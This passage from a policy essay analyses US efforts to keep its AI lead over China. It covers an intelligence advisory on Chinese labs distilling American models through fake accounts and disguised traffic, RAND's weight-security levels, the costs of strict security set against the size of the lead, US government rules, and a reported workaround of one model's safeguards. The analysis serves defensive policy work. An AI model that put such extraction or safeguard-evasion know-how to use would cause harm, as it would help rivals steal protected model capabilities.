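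The government's fullest statement is a joint advisory that the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued on September 8, and which the NSA announced on its website. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of systematic distillation since at least late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the allegations against each company, including that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and from Claude Opus by mid-2026, and that Alibaba had used Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot had allegedly used 18 American models, including Fable 5, for Kimi K2 and K3.

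The agencies were cautious about the state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to CyberScoop, they believe Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. In April, Toner had called for the FBI and the intelligence services to find out whether Chinese companies were coordinating their campaigns, with or without the government's help. The advisory only partly answers that question. A government that knowingly lets its companies do this bears some responsibility, but that is a weaker charge than the state espionage people usually assume when they argue for securing labs.

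None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, but the Chinese government did respond. According to Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, the foreign ministry spoke of "unfounded accusations and smears", and an embassy spokesman called the charges a deliberate attack on China's AI development. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said that distillation is a common and neutral technique, that some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale, and that Washington was applying a double standard to protect its monopoly in computing power. The spokesperson said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against its companies.

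The ministry called the accusations groundless, but it spent much of its answer defending distillation as normal rather than denying that Chinese companies distilled American models. Its point about double standards is partly fair, because every major lab distills models and authors and artists are suing American AI companies for training on their work. The point is weaker against the specific complaint about fake accounts and disguised traffic, since a company can distill an open Chinese model by downloading it, without using either.

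Fedasiuk thinks the United States should punish the fraud but not ban distillation, because anyone who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data, which would make a ban unenforceable. Toner says that a company that used distillation to re-create a competitor's training data might also be acquiring trade secrets by improper means, but treats this as an open legal question.

### How much of China's progress distillation explains

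The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy for developing AI. They believe it has narrowed the performance gap and cut Chinese companies' costs, according to Edwards (2026), in *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns*. They said DeepSeek's claim to have trained a leading model for $5.6 million left out the cost of the data it had obtained by distillation. Anthropic also holds that Chinese labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities they extracted from American models.

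Toner, writing before the advisory, found the public evidence too thin to tell how much distillation had helped Chinese labs. She thought it gave them at least some benefit but was unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. Fedasiuk, writing in August, attributes some of the progress to Chinese engineers. He argues that DeepSeek's R1 owed its efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and that Moonshot developed its own method for getting many AI agents to work together. He expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

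The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a lab's model improved, so it can't settle the dispute. If the average exchange were 1,000 tokens long, the 16 million exchanges from February would contain about 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3. The 151 million exchanges in the later Alibaba campaign would come to only about 1%. So Chinese models must get most of their general knowledge elsewhere.

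But labs use far less data in the later stages, when they teach a model to reason, write programs and carry out long tasks. A few billion tokens of excellent examples could be a large share of that data, and the campaigns concentrated on those skills. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges look small even by this standard, but MiniMax's and Alibaba's do not. So the agencies may be right about some companies and wrong about others.

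A clean test of how much distillation helped would be to train the same model twice, once with answers from American models and once without, and compare the results. The Chinese labs could do this but have no reason to publish the results. The agencies may have better evidence that they keep secret, but the technical details they have published are stronger evidence that distillation happened than that it was central to any lab's success.

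How much blocking distillation would help depends on whether distillation saves Chinese labs a fixed amount of time or sets the pace of their progress. Suppose they are four months behind and answers from American models save them two months on each model. If American companies blocked all distillation, the lead would grow to six months and then stop growing. If Chinese labs instead needed those answers for every new skill, blocking distillation would make them fall further behind each year. Moonshot's continued progress after American companies tightened their defenses fits the first case better, although a lab can keep using answers it collected earlier.

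Anthropic and the US government both have an interest in how much distillation is thought to have helped Chinese models. Anthropic supports export controls on chips, and critics cite strong Chinese models as proof that the controls do not work. Anthropic can reply that the models are strong because of distillation, and that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. That may be true, but making this argument gives Anthropic a motive to overestimate the effect of distillation, while China's government has a motive to underestimate it.

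Just Security offers a reason to act that depends less on the size of the effect. Abilities that companies extract from American models could end up in military and intelligence systems through China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its armed forces. That argument still holds only if Chinese labs could not soon have developed the same abilities themselves.

### Thefts that nobody has reported

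A theft becomes public only if someone notices and reports it. Distillation is easier to notice than spying, because every question passes through the American company's computers and the campaigns involve thousands of accounts. Labs that want the government's help also have a reason to report it. An intruder who copies weights may leave few traces, and a lab that found them might prefer to keep quiet, as OpenAI did about a breach in 2023. Distillation would therefore dominate the public record even if spies had taken much more valuable things.

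The absence of a known theft of weights is some evidence that none has happened. How strong it is depends on the chance that the public would have heard of one. If p is the probability that somebody gave to such a theft beforehand, and d is the chance that it would have come out by now, the probability after hearing of none is

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

Someone who started at 20% should still put the probability at about 18% if they think only one such theft in ten would come out, but should lower it to about 5% if they think eight in ten would. The known cases suggest that the chance of a theft coming out is not high, at least in the short run. More than a year passed between the OpenAI breach and the newspaper report, and Ding had been copying files for about a year and a half before Google investigated him. No one has shown that either the OpenAI hacker or Ding was a professional intelligence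 officer, and a professional would probably be harder to catch.

However, poor detection is not a reason to raise estimates of how much has been taken, so it does not support the Harris brothers' advice to assume that China already has everything.

Reports of distillation can also be exaggerated. Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's records. Toner warns that many methods for catching distillers would also flag legitimate customers, since a software company may send a model thousands of similar requests for ordinary reasons. The agencies suggested that labs quietly give suspected distillers slightly altered answers, but The Next Web objects that a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

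Rivals can learn from the answers a lab sells even if its weights are perfectly safe. The restricted release of Mythos seems to have limited this kind of loss. The Next Web reports that all seven Chinese labs Anthropic had accused of distillation by September had targeted models on general sale, and none had targeted Mythos. But Anthropic told the senators in June that distilling its public models would help China reach Mythos's level sooner.

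## What strong security would cost the lead it protects

A lab that slows its research to keep spies out loses some of the lead it is trying to protect. How much it loses depends mainly on which attackers it has to stop, because keeping out a criminal gang slows research far less than keeping out China's best intelligence officers.

### Five levels of security

Most of the debate uses a scale from RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights. Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts from labs, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to a military takeover. They defined five security levels, each by the attackers that a lab at that level could probably withstand.

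| Level | Attackers the lab could probably stop | Some of the measures the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two independent layers of defense |
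| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a network with no outside connection; eight layers |

The same country may be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5, but at SL5 it wants the weights more. RAND says the leading states can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but give top priority to only a handful. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level, compares a top-priority operation to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public spending years and up to $1 billion. SL4 might therefore be enough until China made an American lab one of its few top targets.

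RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but not the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no defense would seriously hinder a top-priority operation. If either group is right, a lab would gain little by paying for SL5.

Labs do not publish their own security levels. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which falls short even of SL2. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo compared two companies' written policies with the scale. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. A company may do more than it promises in its policy.

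Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard in May 2025, but its staff disagreed about what the standard was for, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the drafting of its current safety policy, says some colleagues believed the aim was to stop even skilled employees with authorized access from stealing weights. He considers that unrealistic in the time they had, and thinks the company probably meets a lower standard that doesn't require stopping such employees. RAND counts insiders among the attackers at SL3, so by this account Anthropic had probably not fully reached SL3 in February 2026.

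No lab is near SL5, which RAND called "currently not possible" in 2024. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that the best current practice falls short of SL5, and that on the present course AI will probably automate AI research before labs reach it. Thiergart helps lead this nonprofit project, whose participants include security staff from the labs.

### What the highest level requires

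Aschenbrenner's list of security measures in Situational Awareness gives an idea of how much a lab would have to change. Its data centers would have no connection to outside networks and be guarded as heavily as the most secure military bases. All its researchers would work in rooms built for handling secret intelligence. They would need security clearances, accept constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave for another job. Each would know only what their own work required. Nobody could run code without several people's approval, and the National Security Agency or a similar body would keep testing the lab's defenses by trying to break in.

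The draft standard treats much of this as an engineering problem. Staff would work on an isolated network that could link several sites, and the weights would sit in smaller *weight enclaves* inside it. Only code that the lab had tested and signed could run in these enclaves. A physical limit on how fast data could leave an enclave would protect the weights even if every other defense failed.

Suppose the limit were 10 gigabytes a day. A thief who controlled every machine in the enclave would still need 150 days to extract a 1.5-terabyte file, about the size of Kimi K3's. If Chinese labs were six months behind, the stolen model would be close to useless to them by the time the last piece arrived.

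The same limit would not work for a model sold to the public. If customers received a trillion tokens of text a day, at roughly four bytes each, four terabytes would leave the data center daily. The draft therefore covers training, research and a lab's internal use of its models. RAND also said that labs needed further research before they could serve models to the public at SL5. For now, SL5 could protect the lead in internal models much better than the lead in public ones. Aschenbrenner wanted equally strict protection for the data centers that serve customers.

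Strong security could also hinder training. Each enclave would have to fit in one facility, and larger transfers would travel between sites on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make it impossible to train one model across several data centers. They suggest, as a speculative idea, that the sites could train separately and exchange their results by drive once a day. The single-facility rule would hinder a lab far more than locked doors would if its next model needed more chips than any one site could hold.

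The chips are a further obstacle. The draft calls for processors that keep the weights encrypted until they are used in computation, even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Current Nvidia processors only partly do this, and chipmakers take years to add such features, so no lab can reach SL5 quickly just by spending more.

Research secrets are harder to protect than model weights because researchers must know an idea to use it, while most employees can use a model without seeing its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of stealing secrets and propose five levels of protection to match RAND's levels for weights. The upper levels require limiting which colleagues can talk to each other, which is likely to slow research more than guards and fences do.

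These measures would also slow some safety research. Scientists who study a model's inner workings need direct access to its weights, so under the draft standard they would have to work inside an enclave and get each piece of code tested and signed. A government that wants a longer lead to have more time for safety would lose part of that time to these delays.

### Ninety percent speed

Aschenbrenner responds to the complaint about speed by arguing that the US is better off keeping "90%-speed algorithmic progress" as a national advantage than losing its whole advantage to Chinese theft. He adds that the government will eventually insist on a crackdown anyway, and that labs will lose less time if they tighten security gradually than if they do it all on the brink of superintelligence.

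His comparison makes the choice look easier than it is. It treats the theft as certain without the security and impossible with it. It also compares speeds, but the lead is how far one country is ahead of the other. If Chinese labs progress independently, American labs working at 90% of their usual speed would lose more than a month of lead every year. A six-month lead would be gone after five years, even without any theft.

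Karnofsky thinks keeping out states would require a sacrifice much greater than 10%. Anthropic's earlier safety policy implied that the company would have to protect its weights against state-backed thieves once its models reached certain abilities, and its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance the models would reach them within two years. He sees no plausible way for the company to be ready by then unless it pauses development, perhaps for years, or puts security so far ahead of everything else that the effect is similar, for example by offering its models only in very limited settings.

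He does not think Anthropic should do either. He argues that the rest of the industry would carry on, and that a company that stopped before it could prove the danger would seem to be raising a false alarm. Preparing for the higher standard had left the company to choose between gradual improvements, which he prefers, and long shots that would probably waste effort. He worries that the focus on weights distracted from dull repairs that would make the company safer from all kinds of attack.

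Karnofsky's conclusion suits his employer, which would lose a great deal of money by pausing. His technical judgment has independent support, though. The SL5 Task Force, which exists to bring about this level of security, does not expect to have it before 2028 or 2029. Anthropic (2026) took a similar position when it announced the new policy. It said it had introduced its 2025 measures at "reasonable costs" but might find the higher levels impossible unless other companies and governments acted too.

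Aschenbrenner and Karnofsky disagree less than they seem to. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that a lab that started late would have to go ahead unprotected or wait. Karnofsky describes a lab facing that choice less than two years later. An estimate like 10% may be right for stopping ordinary industrial spies, or for a lab that began preparing years ago, but far too low for a lab that wants to become secure against state attackers quickly. RAND's experts differed widely on how much the strictest measures would reduce productivity.

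### A break-even example

The following example is only an illustration. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and labs in both countries make their own discoveries at a steady pace. Strong security slows the American labs by 10% for 12 months. By the end of the year they have made 10.8 months' worth of ordinary progress instead of 12, so security has cost 1.2 months of lead. A successful theft would have erased all six months. Security is worth its cost if

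lead × cut in the chance of theft > 12 months × slowdown

The right-hand side of the formula is 1.2 months, so with a six-month lead, security has to cut the chance of a lead-erasing theft by more than 1.2 ÷ 6, or 20 percentage points. Cutting it from 50% to 25% would be enough, but cutting it from 15% to zero would not. With a three-month lead, the cut has to exceed 40 points. The 1.2 months count as lost even if the theft succeeds, because slower American labs would then fall behind a thief that had caught up.

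| Slowdown for 12 months | Lead it costs | Cut needed with a 3-month lead | Cut needed with a 6-month lead | Cut needed with a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.24 months | 8 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 40 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| 25% | 3 months | Cannot pay | 50 points | 25 points |
| 50% | 6 months | Cannot pay | Cannot pay | 50 points |

A 50% slowdown uses up an entire six-month lead, so by this measure it cannot be worthwhile, even if it reduces the chance of theft from 100% to zero. If state-proof security requires slowing down that much, Karnofsky's reluctance is easy to understand.

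Security is worth more to a country that is further ahead. Anthropic's paper on 2028 suggests that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling and distillation. A lead that long would justify much stricter security, even if it slowed the labs much more. The current lead is roughly three to eight months, depending on the test, so security that slows the labs by 10% would have to cut the chance of losing the lead to theft by 15 to 40 percentage points to be worthwhile.

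Nobody knows how much strong security would reduce the chance that China gets the weights. Aschenbrenner quotes an unnamed security expert who thought that even after a private crash program, China would probably still get the weights of an AGI if that were its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%. If "probably" means more than 50%, the government project would cut the chance by at least 40 percentage points. That would justify a 10% slowdown if the lead were six months and roughly break even if it were three. But this is one person's guess from 2024, and it assumes that getting the weights is China's top priority.

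### When the answer changes

The order in which a lab adds its defenses also matters. Suppose one set of measures slows the lab by 2% and cuts the chance of theft by 30 percentage points, and a stricter set slows it by another 8% and cuts the chance by 10 more points. If theft would erase a six-month lead, then over a year the two sets together save an average of 2.4 months of that lead and lose 1.2 months to slower work. But adding the stricter set to the first saves only 0.6 months and loses almost a month.

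Many useful measures wouldn't slow research much, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, monitoring the remaining ones and checking new employees. Aschenbrenner thinks the labs could improve their security a lot by copying secretive hedge funds. RAND found that cost and effort rise steeply from one security level to the next, which is another reason to start with the cheaper and easier measures. But RAND warns against ignoring the rest, because even a perfect defense against hackers doesn't protect against an employee who takes bribes. The last few measures may add little protection until the lab has all of them, at which point they may add a lot.

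If Chinese labs only imitate, both the theft and the slowdown do less damage. After a single theft, the gap would reopen within six months, so the lead would be fully restored by the end of the year. A thief with lasting access who took a new model every two months would still shorten the lead by about five months on average. A 10% slowdown would shorten it by only about 0.6 months, because imitators would still be six months behind American labs, which would make 10% less progress in that time. To make up for the slowdown, security would have to cut the chance of lasting access by only 12 percentage points. Against an imitator, it therefore makes more sense to find intruders quickly than to try to prevent every break-in.

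Preventing the theft of an automated researcher can justify slowing research considerably. In the earlier example, an internal model tripled the pace of American research, and stealing it gained China 12 months of ordinary progress over half a year. Security measures that slowed American research by 10% in that half year would lose 1.8 months of progress, so they would be worthwhile if they cut the chance of theft by more than 15 percentage points. Even measures that slowed it by 50%, losing nine months, would be worthwhile if they cut the chance by more than 75 points.

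That supports saving the strictest security for labs whose models are about to take over AI research, which is the main use that Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. But even if the draft meets its goal, a lab could need six months to switch on SL5 after deciding to. If the lab waited until progress had already tripled in speed, it would make as much progress in those six months, before its new defenses were ready, as it used to make in a year and a half.

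### The people a lab might lose

Strict vetting could also drive researchers away. The draft standard divides staff into five tiers. Staff in the top tiers and their references would be interviewed, and the strictest rules include limits on what people may do after they leave. Nobody could enter the most sensitive rooms alone. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough to stop a state, or whether it needs the government's powers.

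Any system that treats ties to China as a warning sign would affect much of the field. The research group MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures are based on first degree, not birthplace, and the mix at the labs may differ, but no American lab could easily replace so many people.

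The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, suggests that a clumsy search for spies can drive scientists away. It was meant to stop economic espionage, but prosecutors also charged academics with hiding links to Chinese institutions, and several of those cases collapsed. *Caught in the Crossfire*, a 2023 study by Yu Xie and colleagues, surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, and not everyone who thinks about leaving does. But the study also found that departures had increased after the initiative began.

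A lab that lost 5% of its research output because people left would be set back as much as by the 5% slowdown in the example above. The harm could be greater if those people joined Chinese labs, since they would take their knowledge with them. Vetting can therefore reduce the US lead if it drives out loyal researchers.

A lab can limit this harm by vetting fewer people. Some of RAND's experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have authorized access to the weights, though others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. Strict checks on such a small group, based on conduct and finances rather than birthplace, would affect far fewer careers than company-wide rules.

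### Who should pay

If the country gains more from security than the company does, the government has a reason to pay for some of it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, told the White House in 2025 that the industry's underinvestment in security was "a clear market failure". Much like Aschenbrenner, it argued that a lab may fall behind its competitors if it alone pays for strong security. Nevo gives an example of harm that a company would not notice. A foreign state could hide a back door in a model for use in wartime without affecting the company's peacetime profits.

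If only one American lab slowed down to improve its security, a less careful one would overtake it, and the best American model would then be easier to steal. A rule that covered every leading lab would avoid this. In a report on making labs adopt security standards, RAND studied the rules for nuclear, chemical and health care companies. It concluded that such rules work only if a capable authority sets clear requirements, checks that companies follow them and can punish those that don't.

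IFP would rather offer the labs a bargain. The government would create "Special Compute Zones" for data centers that draw at least five gigawatts, as much power as several nuclear reactors produce. It would speed up permits and help finance power plants in the zones, and in return companies would have to protect their models against state attackers. If quicker permits let a lab open a new data center two months earlier, that could make up for security measures slowing its work by 10% for a year.

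Other proposals have the government supply what companies lack. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) argues that state hackers may be too strong for even the richest company to counter alone. It asks for federal standards equivalent to SL4 and SL5, research into the missing technology, and secret briefings to labs about threats. Nevo proposes government-owned SL5 data centers that companies would help run, much as they do at the national laboratories. Engineers would start with small pilot sites that can run finished models but not train new ones. Government hackers would also attack important AI systems every quarter.

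The full-scale data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars, which is a lot for a security program but not for the AI industry. According to Brookings, the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, and $30 billion would be less than 5% of that.

Nevo wants to build these tools now without yet requiring labs to use them. Building them would cost money but barely slow the labs, since the slowdown begins only when a lab moves its work into the secure buildings. This answers part of Karnofsky's objection, because most of the two years he describes would go into developing things that do not exist yet. Somebody would still have to decide when labs should start using the tools, and each lab would have the same reasons as before to wait for its competitors to go first.

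### Stopping until the labs are secure

Harjas (2026) concludes from the same facts that America should not let its labs advance the frontier until they can withstand attacks by states. The essay, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, published on the forum LessWrong in December, points out that security startups have broken into frontier labs within hours, and a state could do far more. Like Aschenbrenner, Harjas fears above all the theft of an automated researcher, which would leave no lead to use for safety work.

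By the arithmetic above, this looks like a bad idea. If Chinese labs progress independently, a 12-month American pause would turn a six-month lead into a six-month deficit. If they only imitate, they would catch up with the last American model and stall there, and the United States could resume from a tie, with its labs secure. Most of the evidence puts China somewhere in between, so the United States would probably lose its lead if it paused alone for a long time.

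The arithmetic counts only months, however, so a tie between two countries with today's models comes out no better than a tie between two countries with superhuman researchers. Harjas mainly worries about the second kind, in which neither side could slow down for safety without falling behind. Someone who shares that fear could reasonably give up the lead to avoid such a tie, although a pause would help only if China did not then build a superhuman researcher by itself.

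Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, makes this last point about safety in general. He argues against stopping alone and hoping that others will follow. If a worldwide pause is impossible, he would have the most careful companies stay ahead, agree to stop together at the last moment, and use their whole lead for research on controlling superintelligence. Security would protect that lead but also use up some of it. A 10% slowdown for a year would reduce a six-month lead to 4.8 months.

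## What US government documents say and require

The federal government has so far made American labs bear few of these costs. Since 2024, presidents, agencies and members of Congress have often cited the lead over China as a reason to protect AI companies' work, but most of the resulting documents bind only federal agencies. The few federal rules that bind labs apply to those that export their models or sell to the military. None applies to a lab just because it builds one of the country's best models.

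### Biden's memorandum and export rule

In his National Security Memorandum on AI of October 2024, President Biden gave two reasons for securing labs, which were to keep the United States ahead and to keep AI from helping people make weapons. He made foreign operations against American AI companies a top intelligence priority and told agencies to warn developers promptly about hackers and spies. The memorandum also introduced the term "critical technical artifacts" for anything that would make a model's abilities much cheaper to re-create or use. These include model weights and, in some cases, training data and code.

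A memorandum of this kind instructs federal agencies, so it placed no requirements on the labs. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI and ordered officials to review the policies that followed from it, including the memorandum.

The AI Diffusion rule of January 13, 2025, would have required companies to get a license to send the weights of the largest closed models to many countries. It set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations during training, which would take about four months on 10,000 chips that each completed 10^15 operations a second.

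The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, again gave both reasons in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spoke of a responsibility "to preserve and extend American AI leadership". The bureau warned that AI could help malicious people develop chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance.

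The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, however much computing was used to train it. Guarding such a model would not have kept its capabilities from rivals or terrorists, who could already download a better one. Each strong open release would therefore have exempted some closed models. For example, CAISI found in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, was about as capable as GPT-5, so the rule would no longer have covered closed models weaker than those two.

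Requiring an export license does little to stop a spy. The rule did set security conditions, but only for weights that companies kept abroad, not for those that American labs kept at home. Its text, archived by Toner's center at Georgetown as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), let companies from allied countries store controlled weights in many other countries if the building met certain security guidelines. The rule thus dealt with only one route to theft, in which a company moves a model to a badly guarded site abroad.

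In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Officials called it burdensome and said it treated friendly countries as second-class customers. AGORA lists the rule as defunct. The law firm Mayer Brown wrote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the government had a policy of not enforcing it. In practice, no company now needs a license under the rule to send weights abroad.

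### What the labs asked for and what the Action Plan offered

In early 2025, the Trump administration asked the public for advice on its own AI plan. Anthropic asked for secure channels for labs and intelligence agencies to share warnings, faster security clearances for lab staff, and new federal security standards for the computers that train and run models. It also suggested that the government use its purchasing to reward companies that protected their systems better.

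OpenAI warned that DeepSeek's progress showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would spare companies from following different laws in each state, but it did not ask for binding security standards. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy went furthest by requesting federal standards equivalent to SL4 and SL5.

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The item on lab security, "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations", opens with "Maintaining American leadership in AI". It does not mention pathogens or other weapons, so it is a clear statement of the lead-preservation rationale. Its only recommendation, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gives in full, is that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies work with leading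 developers to help them protect their innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. The plan requires nothing of the companies and sets no deadline or security level for them to meet.

*Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, praised the plan's emphasis on physical security and cybersecurity for frontier labs. It cited Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* for the claim that labs could not yet keep their weights and secrets from China. However, the plan's one recommendation to collaborate is far from the crackdown that Aschenbrenner wanted.

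The plan's strictest language on security concerns the government's own use of AI. It calls for data centers that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's description of SL5. These centers are for the military and the intelligence agencies, because officials expect to process some of the country's most sensitive data there. The White House asked for new technical standards for them, to be written with industry's help. Labs could adopt those standards for their own research, and the work might produce some of the missing technology that Nevo wants the government to develop, but the plan doesn't require labs to use either.

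The same plan promotes open-weight models. The White House wrote that America needs leading open models "founded on American values", and that such models have geostrategic value because they could become global standards for business and research. It let each developer choose between open and closed models but wanted the government to create a supportive environment for open ones. Its proposals included giving startups and academics easier access to computing power and encouraging small businesses to adopt open models.

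Anyone in China may download an American open model, so this policy gives away the kind of file that the security item is meant to protect. The two policies can coexist if companies publish only models that are well behind their best. They are also compatible for officials like David Sacks, who think that winning means having the world run on American technology, which can include foreigners using American weights. However, an American company that published its best model would give China as much as a theft of the weights would, and the White House would leave that decision to the company.

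Another passage in the plan suggests that secrecy would not preserve the lead for long. To explain why the government should test American models, it describes the risks these models pose as a likely "preview for what foreign adversaries will possess in the near future". The plan's export-control items also name chips and chipmaking equipment, not model weights. The plan would try to slow China mainly by limiting its computing power, which China could not gain through theft from a lab.

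### Military contracts as a way to require security

The defense act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Section 6601 directs the head of the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

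A separate bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, gives a better idea of what such guidance might contain. It would require the NSA to recommend ways of vetting staff, controlling access to networks and catching spies, with an unclassified version for industry within a year, according to MeriTalk. Senator Todd Young said the bill would help "preserve America's technology advantages", as FedScoop reported. Aschenbrenner and RAND also recommend these measures. But guidance is not binding, so a company can ignore any measure it thinks too slow or expensive.

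Section 1513 of the act is the closest thing in federal law to a security requirement for labs. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the secretary of defense to develop a security framework and then write it into the rules for military contractors. The protection must be proportionate to the harm that stealing or tampering with the AI would do to national security or foreign policy. The framework must prioritize the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements must be similar to those for the government's national security systems.

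The section covers a system's source code, training data and methods as well as its weights, so it protects algorithmic secrets too. But it applies only to AI that the Defense Department acquires. If OpenAI sells the Pentagon a model, the section covers that model's weights but not those of a better model that OpenAI keeps for its own research. It can still protect some of the better model's methods, because a lab often uses many of the same methods in its next model.

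That is a serious gap because, under the lead-preservation rationale, a model that can automate AI research is the most important thing to protect. A lab might find it simpler to protect everything to the Pentagon's standard than to run two networks. Or it might put the Pentagon's copy in a secure building and leave its research network as it was.

The Pentagon also cannot influence every lab through its purchases. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies, including Anthropic. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude, it signed new agreements with eight other companies in May 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). If Anthropic stops supplying the military altogether, it will have no duties under Section 1513, although its models, including Mythos, are among those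 China has most reason to steal.

Congress also told the secretary to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, and to consider the effect on the country's "technological leadership". A contractor could therefore cite the American lead to argue against a strict requirement, just as the hawks cite it to argue for one. Congress did not say how to strike the balance, so a secretary who accepted Aschenbrenner's estimate of a 10% slowdown could justify much stricter rules than one who accepted Karnofsky's view that state-proof security might take years.

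The secretary had to send Congress a progress report within 180 days, or by June 16, 2026. The section sets no deadline for the framework or for contractors to comply. There is little public evidence of progress on either provision since the act passed.

### The June order and the letter to Anthropic

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release, and officials help them choose "trusted partners" who may use it early (S&P Global, 2026). The NSA has a leading role in the testing. Its deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026). The testing can show officials how much harm a stolen model could do, which would help them decide which models need the most protection, but it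 doesn't make models harder to steal.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department took the strongest action that any US agency had taken over a particular AI model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an *is-informed letter*, a private notice to one company that it needs an export license. The letter covered Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public on June 9 with safeguards to stop people from using it to find flaws in software, and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had to obtain a license before giving any foreigner access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

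Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had told Anthropic that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that this method uncovered only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Bloomberg reporters who saw Lutnick's letter to Anthropic wrote that it cited export laws but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026).

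Lutnick's official reason was therefore the harm foreign spies might do with the models' hacking abilities, and he said nothing about Chinese labs catching up. The letter restricted who could use the models through Anthropic's own service, which would not affect a thief who had a copy of the weights. It did not order Anthropic to guard the weights better, and nobody had accused the company of losing them.

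It is hard to know whether this was the whole reason. The administration had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, said the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global reports that he declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House first. He also said other departments had not reviewed the decision, because the law did not require it. But Anthropic was not the only company affected. On June 26, OpenAI said it was limiting its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials had wider worries about what such models could do.

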